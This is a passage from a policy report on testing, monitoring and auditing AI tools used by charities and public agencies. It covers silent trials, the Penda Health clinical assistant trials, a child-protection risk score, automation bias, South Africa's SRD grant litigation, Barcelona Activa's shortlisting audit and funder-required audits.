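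The chatbots in this study are now old, but in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers reply that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health advised seeking care within a day or two, instead of going to an emergency department, in more than half of the emergency cases. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up such tests accounts for part of the failure. Both tests used scenarios without members of the public, so they can't show whether newer chatbots have narrowed the gap that Bean and colleagues found. The gap could easily be wider for a charity's clients, because everyone in the 2024 study spoke English and had signed up to an online research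 platform.

### From silent trial to rollout

| Step | What it can show | Who bears the risk | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Whether the tool works on current cases, for each group | Very few people, though someone may miss a useful warning | Much worse results than on old cases, or failure for one group |
| Staffed pilot | How staff and clients use the tool | A small number of clients, with staff checking each output | A dangerous output that reaches a client, or staff who no longer check |
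| Randomised comparison | Whether people are better off with the tool than without it | Clients who get a harmful tool, or go without a helpful one | Serious harm, or a benefit so clear that withholding the tool is wrong |
| Staged rollout | Whether the results hold in new places and at larger scale | More people at each stage | Errors above the agreed limit at a new site |

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their model on new patients without showing doctors its predictions, so no child was affected. The model predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On old images it had an AUC of 0.90. On new patients at the same Toronto hospital, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, but the main cause was that the hospital had saved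 the new images in a different file format. After the team corrected this, the AUC on the same patients rose to 0.85. A benefits office's tool could fail in a similar way if a new form recorded an unanswered question as "no".

A charity can run a silent trial of a chatbot by having it draft answers to real questions while staff reply as usual without seeing the drafts. Someone else then compares the drafts with the staff's replies. A silent trial of a fraud model needs extra checks, because unchecked cases have no known outcome.

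Silent trials have no standard length. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial with 1,052 admissions, which the researchers evaluated month by month. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, reports that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance. A deployer should therefore set the length and the pass mark in advance, and make the trial long enough to include its busiest weeks and enough people from each group.

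An agency can also use a staged rollout to test a tool, by drawing lots to decide which offices get it first and comparing them with the offices still waiting. The International Rescue Committee expanded aprendIA, a chatbot for teachers in north-east Nigeria, from about 400 teachers to 4,700, and expected to reach more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. It designed the tool for weak internet connections and the messaging apps teachers already had. Many teachers can reach the tool, but these numbers don't measure whether their pupils learn more, and the organisation says it doesn't yet know whether its current AI programmes will have the impact it hopes for.

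### Two studies in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the AI assistant. For the others, the assistant ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many problems flagged red unresolved as those who didn't. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the assistant was often too slow to be useful, which earlier testing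 had missed. After Penda made it faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, clinicians began to act on more alerts.

Independent doctors then reviewed 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

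*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fewer errors on paper meant healthier patients, in a randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. Some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the assistant, which cost about four US cents per patient.

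The trial was too small to show whether patients benefit. Its best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the sample-size formula used earlier for false positive rates, detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, takes about 10,800 patients per group, more than twice as many as the trial had.

The real requirement is even higher because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients. They had a good reason, since a clinician can't forget the assistant's advice when the next patient comes in. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

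1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 90 patients each and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is 1.89. Anyone who randomises caseworkers or offices has the same problem, and adding more caseworkers helps more than adding clients to each.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72%. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem in this study than trusting bad advice. Clinicians had no extra incentives to use the assistant, unlike in the earlier study.

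The trial has two important gaps on structural bias. Its subgroup analysis covered only sex, age and the time of the visit, so it can't show whether poorer patients benefited as much as others. It also excluded people the researchers couldn't contact afterwards, who probably included some of the poorest.

### A risk score for child protection

The child protection trial in *Better Together?* comes closest to testing whether a scoring model helps disadvantaged people. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of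 cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records instead of the agency's own decisions. Children in the score group had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference in an index combining six kinds of hospital visit was significant. The total number of investigations didn't change, and teams didn't investigate more children with high scores. The teams' discussion notes suggest that with the score, they didn't have to piece together a family's history and could focus more on the new report, which the model didn't use.

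The results by race are promising but uncertain. Without the score, Black children of below-average predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children of similar risk, but with it the two rates were close. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills also estimated that the score reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers withdrew after finding an error in how their software handled the test.

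*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Fewer children were later reported for maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, partly because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. Staff in the two trials used similar scores in very different ways, so a deployer can't assume that another agency's result will hold in its own office.

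### Does a human decision make a tool safe?

Deployers often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight but also explicitly mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Whether human review helps depends on two numbers besides the tool's own error rate *e*. Suppose staff correct a share *k* of the tool's wrong outputs, but also change a share *u* of its right ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

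*e*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*)*u*

The table applies this to a hypothetical tool that is equally accurate for two groups of claimants.

| | Steady pay | Irregular pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's outputs that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs that staff correct | 70% | 40% |
| Right outputs that staff wrongly change | 2% | 6% |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 4.8% | 11.4% |

Review halves the errors for people with steady pay and increases them for people with irregular pay. An audit of the tool alone would find no difference between the groups.

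Experiments suggest that people do not reliably catch a biased tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

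Frequent disagreement with a tool doesn't prove good oversight either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, yet made about as many errors as judges without it. It also cites evidence that prejudice may play a part when judges depart from a recommendation, since Black defendants received longer sentences.

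The Colorado trial shows that human review can work, but those workers had information the model lacked, discussed each case as a team, and had the authority to disregard the score. A caseworker who has two minutes per case and only the tool's data has none of these advantages. The claim that a human makes the decision therefore needs testing in each office. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) similarly urges agencies that look for fraud to use pilots to study how examiners act on scores.

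One test is to hide the score from randomly chosen reviewers, or in randomly chosen cases, and compare decisions made with and without it. Universal Credit caseworkers who check requests for advances never see the score. Another test is to ask reviewers to record a decision before they see the score. If they nearly always change their decision to match the score when the two differ, their review adds little.

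A deployer can also plant known errors in the normal workload, using, say, 50 closed or invented cases with deliberately wrong outputs, and count how many the staff correct. If they correct 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. The planted errors should include both wrongful flags and missed cases, spread across the groups the deployer is worried about. Staff should know such cases exist, but not which they are, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals. The deployer must also make sure that no decision from a planted case reaches a real client.

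Comparing overrides by group means counting how often staff make the tool's decisions harsher or more lenient for each group. Suppose staff reject the tool's "urgent" label for 10% of English speakers and 25% of Somali speakers. The tool may be worse at judging Somali speakers' cases, and the overrides may be correcting its mistakes, or staff may take Somali speakers' requests less seriously. To find out which, an experienced reviewer can judge a sample of the disputed cases without seeing the client's language or who made each decision.

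If staff fail these tests, explanations may help a little. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explaining how fair a tool was reduced most measures of bias, but found no significant effect on automation bias. The deployer could do better to spend the money on more time per case, or on a second reviewer for the decisions that are hardest to reverse. It can repeat the test to see whether either change helps.

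### Trying tools on people who cannot easily refuse

A person can decline to join an online study without losing anything, but someone who depends on an agency for food may think that refusing to join a trial will put them at the back of the queue, even if the agency promises otherwise. Someone other than the caseworker should therefore ask for consent, and the caseworker shouldn't learn who refused.

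It also matters what people are consenting to. In the Nairobi trial, patients gave written consent before the visit, and only about 3% of those eligible declined. In the earlier study, patients who signed Penda's general form agreed to the use of their data for research, but the form didn't let them choose whether their clinician used the assistant. An ethics committee accepted this because the study didn't change the care patients would have received anyway during the rollout. That reasoning is harder to accept for a tool that can leave someone without money for rent.

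Child protection agencies often can't ask each family for consent, because many families they decide not to investigate never learn that anyone reported them. An agency can instead consult parents who have been through the system, seek approval from an independent ethics committee, announce the trial publicly and limit what the tool can influence.

As in the refugee camp example, people can refuse freely only if the non-AI route is about as fast as the AI route. The agency should track who uses each route and how long they wait. People who can't read or don't have a phone need the non-AI route whether or not they object to AI.

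Participants should be paid for any extra work, such as interviews, and compensated for harm. The pay should be low enough that a desperate person wouldn't accept a risk to get it. Before the pilot, the agency can set aside money for harm and agree to restore lost payments, extend missed deadlines and cover costs such as late-rent fees, without making clients prove who was at fault.

Withholding a tool can also do harm. If the effect in Colorado was real, the children whose teams couldn't see the score had about 80 more hospital visits for injuries than they would have had with it. (This assumes half of the 4,681 children were in that group, at 0.034 extra visits each.) Nobody knew beforehand whether the score would help or harm, so a lottery was a fair way to find out. When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for all new reports. The agency should promise this at the start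 of a trial, and have an independent person review the results along the way, with the power to end the trial early.

*Transforming sepsis management* notes that consent becomes complicated in a silent trial, when a hospital withholds predictions that doctors could have acted on. If the model predicts that a child is in immediate danger, someone outside the trial should review the case and step in if the warning seems right. The researchers can then report these cases separately.

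### What a small charity can do

A charity with five employees can learn a lot about a chatbot before clients rely on it, even though it can't run a trial with thousands of people. It could start with a silent trial of about 100 recent questions and then watch 15 clients use the chatbot, one at a time. Each client gets an invented problem, such as a letter with a deadline, and afterwards says what they would do next. The observer shouldn't help. If a difficulty affects one client in five, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will run into it, but the chance falls to 54% if the difficulty affects one in twenty.

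The charity should choose people who are likely to struggle, including some who write little, share a phone or have an old one with little data. It should show them the correct answer before they leave.

After that, staff could use the chatbot to draft answers for a month while still speaking to clients themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefit caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Each week, a colleague could slip in a few wrong drafts to see whether staff still read them properly, and catch any that staff approve before they reach clients. The charity also keeps a simple log of the client's language, what staff changed and why, and whether the client came back confused.

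The first live use should cover only low-risk questions, such as opening hours and which documents to bring, at one site and during hours when someone can take over. It would be reasonable to stop the trial after one dangerous answer, or after two weeks in which staff can't keep up with their checks.

These steps can reveal common problems, but they can't show that clients end up better off. If more clients meet their deadlines that month, the reason might be a new volunteer or a quiet period at the immigration office, so the charity shouldn't tell donors that the chatbot caused the improvement. It could get better evidence of the chatbot's effect by joining with similar charities and drawing lots to decide which of them starts using it first.

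## How are harms found after launch, and who can check?

A pilot lasts a few weeks or months, but a tool may run for years. In that time the vendor updates it, different people apply, and the rules for aid change. Deployers therefore need to keep measuring after launch, and outsiders need a way to check the results.

### What to monitor

A deployer should keep calculating the error rates it chose before launch, for the same groups, which means checking some cases the tool did not flag. Suppose a housing charity's tool marks 1,000 of 10,000 applicants as urgent. Staff review a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find 6 people who were about to lose their homes. The tool has probably missed about 180 such people in total (95% confidence interval roughly 80 to 390).

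The deployer should also log and date every change to the model, the rules and the mix of clients. If a group's error rate jumps in May, for example, staff can see that the vendor released an update in April.

The hardest people to monitor are those who give up or never apply. Staff can count how many people who start an application finish the form, provide the documents, get a decision and receive the money, and break down the counts by language and type of phone. To account for people who never apply, the deployer needs an outside estimate of who is eligible, such as one from a household survey.

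### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to South African adults with little or no income. About 8 million people receive it. An automated system checks applicants' details against their bank accounts and government databases.

In April 2022 new regulations made applications online-only, cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350, and let the bank check override the databases when they conflicted. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the grant, gives the numbers before and after the change. The last row is calculated from those numbers.

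| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Share approved | 69% | 69% |

An agency that monitored only its approval rate would have noticed nothing, although approvals had fallen by 5.3 million.

Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) blames the digital process for the fall in recipients. The lower income limit probably also explains much of the fall. After a court settlement raised the limit to R624, applications recovered to 14 million by March 2023, even though people still had to apply online. The state approved only 8.3 million of them, though it has estimated that about 18.3 million people of eligible age have incomes below the limit.

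Some refusals come from the way the system defines income. Wits University explains that the system could count any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money received for somebody else. A woman who is sent R700 to buy groceries for a sick neighbour would be over the limit that month.

Nobody has a firm count of wrongful refusals. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which brought the case, cited research suggesting that the system wrongly refused 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, a false negative rate of 35%. The estimate dates from 2021 and relies on officials' remarks that the unemployment data were one to two years old, so it is only a rough guide to the present system.

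In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the two groups and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those behind the bank and database checks. He found no reasonable justification for making vulnerable people apply online, and ordered the government to accept in-person applications. He also ruled that gifts and one-off payments are not income, and ordered gradual increases in the grant and the income limit. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) adds that the government must deal with late and missing payments to people it has already approved.

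The government appealed. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, its lawyers said at the hearing on 25 August 2026 that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, and that processing about 15 million people by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". The cost estimate mostly concerns a higher grant and a higher income limit, so it doesn't justify refusing people who qualify under the present limit. The worry about paralysis is a better argument against checking every case by hand than against helping people without phones at an office. One judge asked why the agency could not offer that help. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

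The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled on the SRD grant by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028, but its plan for a permanent income support policy is on hold until the judgment.

### Appeals and complaints as evidence

The government's lawyers accepted that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, but said that applicants could appeal and have their information corrected. But since August 2021 the rules had barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so someone whose record still showed an old job could not send in a dismissal letter. The state conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

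Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, according to the two groups, 99% of appeals fail. This could mean that the appeals repeated the original mistakes, although in another system such a high failure rate could mean that nearly all refusals were correct.

A deployer can find out which explanation is right by giving 100 randomly chosen failed appeals to a reviewer who didn't make the first decision and who can ask for new evidence. If the reviewer would reverse 30 of them, the appeals process is failing. The deployer should also compare how many people in each group appeal, because a high success rate doesn't help people who don't appeal.

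Complaints are even harder to interpret. The number of complaints from a group is roughly

clients × error rate × share of affected people who complain

The last factor can differ enormously. The table shows an invented advice service.

| | English speakers | Farsi speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful errors | 160 (2%) | 200 (10%) |
| Affected people who complain | 30% | 2% |
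| Complaints | 48 | 4 |
| Complaints per 1,000 clients | 6 | 2 |

Farsi speakers suffer errors five times as often but complain a third as often. They might not know an answer was wrong, might fear that complaining will affect their case, or might find only an English complaint form. If the service adds a Farsi phone line, complaints will probably rise even if the chatbot improves, so managers shouldn't have targets for reducing them.

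The four Farsi complaints are still useful, because one good description can lead staff to a fault that affects hundreds of people. To learn how common the fault is, the service could phone a random sample of clients in their own language and ask what happened after they got advice. Advice centres and community groups can pass on problems from people who would never complain directly.

### A monitoring schedule

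The intervals and limits below are suggestions. A tool that affects evictions needs closer attention than one that recommends training courses.

| When | What to check | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Serious incidents, outages and new complaints | Pause the affected function the same day if the tool may have cost someone money, shelter or safety |
| Every month | Flag rates, drop-outs, waiting times and staff overrides, by group | Investigate if a group's rate moves by more than a quarter from its usual level, and pause if nobody can explain the change within a month |
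| Every three months | Random checks of unflagged or refused cases, and a new review of some failed appeals | Pause the tool for any group whose error rate is probably above the agreed limit |
| Every year | Eligible people who never apply, interviews with clients, and an outside audit | Reconsider the tool if it reaches any group less well than the old process did |
| Before a change to the model, rules or client group | The tests from before launch | Don't use the changed tool until it passes |

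Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A team that compares ten groups every month can expect about six a year by chance. If a harm is easy to reverse, the team can wait for a second month's data before acting. It should act immediately when the harm may be hard to reverse, such as when a tool tells a refugee to contact the embassy of the country they fled.

If pausing the tool would leave clients with no service, the person appointed before launch to make that decision will hesitate, so the deployer should have a replacement service ready.

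### Barcelona Activa

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how much a single overall figure can hide. It audited how Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, chooses candidates for employers. A staff member turns a vacancy into search terms, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and shortlists candidates from the results. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

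Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked much less equal.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
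| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs are warning signs under the four-fifths rule, as is the ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55 compared with men of the same age. The agency also matched women to vacancies that paid €1,147 a year less on average. The gap persisted in 15 of 20 sectors, so women's choice of sector doesn't fully explain it.

The hiring figures are weaker evidence of equality than they seem, because Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it sends an employer a shortlist. The evidence of unequal shortlisting also has gaps, because 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender and the data contained nothing on skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because staff match candidates to vacancies. But staff may well follow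 a candidate's stated wish to work part-time.

The audit's results for smaller groups need more caution. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist only 0.295 times as often as men, but this comes from 285 records, and one person can account for many of them. None of these records led to a referral to an employer, but at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, only 1.5 referrals would be expected, and there would be none by chance nearly a quarter of the time. Candidates from other EU countries reached the shortlist 5.8% of the time, against 10.3% for Spanish candidates, but Galdón-Clavell had no data on language skills or on whether employers recognised their qualifications.

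The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An employer's prejudice would normally leave at least a few older people on the register, so their complete absence looks more like the result of a registration rule or a deletion during data cleaning. Galdón-Clavell lists a failure to reach older people and a fault in the data as possible explanations. Barcelona Activa could probably find out by asking its staff whether they have ever registered anyone that age.

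Between 2017 and 2022, the gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If the gap had shrunk only in proportion to the overall rate, it would still have been about 3.3 points, so something else must also have changed. The cause is unknown because the agency keeps no record of staff's search terms. An audit in either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other, which is Galdón-Clavell's main argument for continuous monitoring.

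TalentClue's vendor did not give the agency or the auditors its matching and ranking rules, or the results of any fairness tests. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record whether they do. So the auditors could measure unequal results but could not tell how much the platform, the staff or the pool of candidates contributed to them. The agency could fix part of this without the vendor's help by saving every search and removing the sex filter where there is no lawful reason for it.

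### The Universal Credit review test

The UK's live test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review gives outsiders far less to examine. When IBTimes UK reported the test in November 2026, researchers warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. But DWP's answer to Parliament that October gave no referral or outcome rates by protected characteristic.

DWP could start by publishing those rates. It could also publish how many reviews lead to a correction, including corrections in the claimant's favour, and how long honest claimants wait for the result. It already reviews claims selected in other ways, so it has a comparison group. Claims picked at random would be a more useful comparison, because the older selection methods may also be biased.

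DWP should also count how often it reviews the same person. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a claimant who says that DWP kept reviewing her claim despite knowing her history of suicidal thoughts. Her case is evidence that reviews can harm claimants, regardless of how DWP selects the claims. A model could make the problem worse, because someone whose circumstances stay the same may get the same high score every time. DWP could prevent this by not reviewing claimants again for a set period after they pass a review, unless it has new evidence.

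Independent researchers can find harms that such figures miss. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes a two-year project with researchers at York Law School on how DWP introduced the reviews and how claimants experience them. The project's report came out in September 2026, two months before the news of the AI test. Similar interviews with people the model selects would be a good follow-up.

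### Who can audit a tool?

An audit is a structured, independent examination of a specific tool, with documented findings. Practitioners usually classify checks by the checker's relationship to the organisation being checked.

| Who does the checking | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's or vendor's own staff (first-party) | Nearly everything their employer holds | They may share its assumptions, and it decides what to publish |
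| Outsiders working under an agreement with the deployer, vendor or funder (second-party) | Whatever the agreement allows | The client can narrow the questions or keep the report secret |
| Outsiders without such an agreement (third-party) | Public documents, affected people's records and their own experiments | They may get no data and struggle to find the cause of a problem |
| Experts appointed by a court | Whatever the court can compel | They usually arrive after the harm |

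Audit labels are not always consistent. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital tool, second-party in one place and third-party in another. A reader can judge an audit's independence better by asking who paid for it, who chose the auditor and who could have stopped publication.

Auditors can find many problems even without the deployer's cooperation. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires worked from the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and found contaminated training data and a biased database. In a 2022 constitutional case, a court ordered experts to examine the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to look for fugitives. The law allowed the system to look only for people on the fugitive list, but the experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on it. The court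 declared the system unconstitutional.

In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system used to match government records that belong to the same person. A wrong match could make a poor applicant appear to own someone else's car. Amnesty never got access to the system, so it published its method and its human rights findings without a full audit.

Auditors disagree about how much access they need. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the AI "black box" largely a myth, arguing that what happened to people is usually more informative than a model's inner workings. Galdón-Clavell's Barcelona paper cites researchers who argue that, for a rigorous audit, auditors need to see a model's internals and how the organisation uses it, as well as test it from outside. The Barcelona results support both views. Outcome data were enough to find the disparities,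 but the agency can't tell from this data whether to change its software or its staff's habits. A deployer can therefore pause a tool based on outcomes alone, but will often need more access to fix it.

### How rare are published audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no full audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

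Gemma Galdon Clavell runs Eticas, which sells audits, and is president of an international association of algorithm auditors, so she has a commercial interest in the shortage. Eticas also carried out many of the evaluations the paper discusses. The count is hard to check because the paper names only about six published audits and is unclear about how it counts groups of related assessments. One Chilean university laboratory alone has assessed more than a dozen public models. Even if the true number is several times higher, most of these systems have probably never had a published independent check.

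The main exception is the Robot Laura audit, which the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published in full in 2021. By then the tool had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. It estimates a patient's risk from the last five sets of vital signs within 24 hours. Its warnings were less reliable for young women. Eticas recommended telling hospital staff about this, recalibrating the tool and publishing its error rates by group.

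The developer supplied the audit's data, which came from one hospital. Each hospital negotiates its own alert levels with the developer, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The natural next step is to repeat the analysis in several more hospitals, including some the developer doesn't choose.

Eticas also made thirteen lighter assessments with the German development agency GIZ between 2022 and 2026, covering projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee harvests from photographs, Eticas recommended balancing women and men better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any data. A chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had well-checked sources, but no plan for AI-related incidents and no structured defence against messages designed to manipulate it. It was also unclear which organisation would be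 responsible if the advice harmed a farmer.

These assessments show that outsiders can find fixable problems early with modest effort, but not how well the tools treat people in daily use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't call them audits. Teams that followed the advice gained no certificate, funding or advantage in winning contracts, so busy teams had little reason to follow it beyond good intentions.

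### Should funders require audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose that development banks, aid agencies and foundations make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI, and pay for it. The evaluation would be more demanding for tools with more power over people, continue after launch and focus on the tool's effects. The contract, signed before anyone knew the results, would guarantee their publication. According to the paper, about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in international development, and none is known to impose a binding condition of this kind.

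Their best argument is that funders can act where regulators can't or won't. They compare the proposal with medical research, where clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after journals began requiring registration for publication in 2005. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed, but a fall that large suggests that advance commitments make it harder to publish only favourable results.

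Their own experience also shows how the proposal could fail. A funder prompted the audit of the Latin American child-welfare model, but the institutions that commissioned it never published the report. Funders want their projects to look successful too, so the right to publish should belong to the auditor or to a body that neither the funder nor the deployer controls.

New York's law requires audits of hiring tools, but Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted one. Of those audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with bad results had a reason not to post them. An audit requirement achieves little unless somebody checks compliance and withholds money from those who ignore it.

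Audits also use money that could pay for services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say their projects had modest budgets but give no prices. A charity that uses a chatbot to summarise meeting notes doesn't need an audit. Funders could sensibly start with tools that can deny people money, safety or care, and include the cost of the audit in the grant so that small charities don't have to find the money. It is also uncertain whether audits lead to better treatment, because Eticas doesn't know whether anyone followed its advice on the child-welfare model. Funders could find out by paying auditors to return a year later.

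The proposal would do little about tools that governments fund through taxes, such as the South African grant system and DWP's model. Pressure on those has to come from parliaments, courts, national auditors and the press.

### Redress and shutting a tool down

When a deployer discovers that its tool has harmed people, it should look for everyone affected, including those who never complained. It can do this only if it has kept each case's inputs, the tool's version, the output and the final decision. Suppose a benefits office learns that, since an update in March, its tool has misread the income of self-employed people. It runs the corrected version on the 4,000 cases decided since the update, and 120 results change. Staff review those cases, restore the payments and contact each person, although only 15 had complained.

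Back payments may not cover the whole loss. Someone who missed three months of benefits may also have taken out an expensive loan or lost their flat. The office can quickly offer a fixed sum, without requiring proof of everyday expenses such as food, and let people with larger losses claim more. It should also correct any records it has shared with other agencies, such as a fraud marker.

People who gave up before applying won't appear in the log. To reach them, the office can reopen the application period, accept late claims and ask local advice groups to publicise this.

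Delay itself causes harm. A South African who qualified for R370 a month but was wrongly refused it throughout the 22 months from the High Court's ruling to late November 2026 would have missed R8,140. A court can order repayment, but by then the person will already have gone without meals the money would have bought.

Before a deployer shuts a tool down for good, it has to decide who will do the tool's work and what will happen to cases already in the queue. It can practise by switching the tool off for a day. A "high risk" label from the tool can influence caseworkers for years if it stays in a case file, and it can end up in the training data for the next model. The deployer should remove these labels from working files, but keep a restricted copy for as long as people can still appeal or claim compensation. It should then monitor the replacement in the same way, even if the replacement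 is caseworkers using a spreadsheet.
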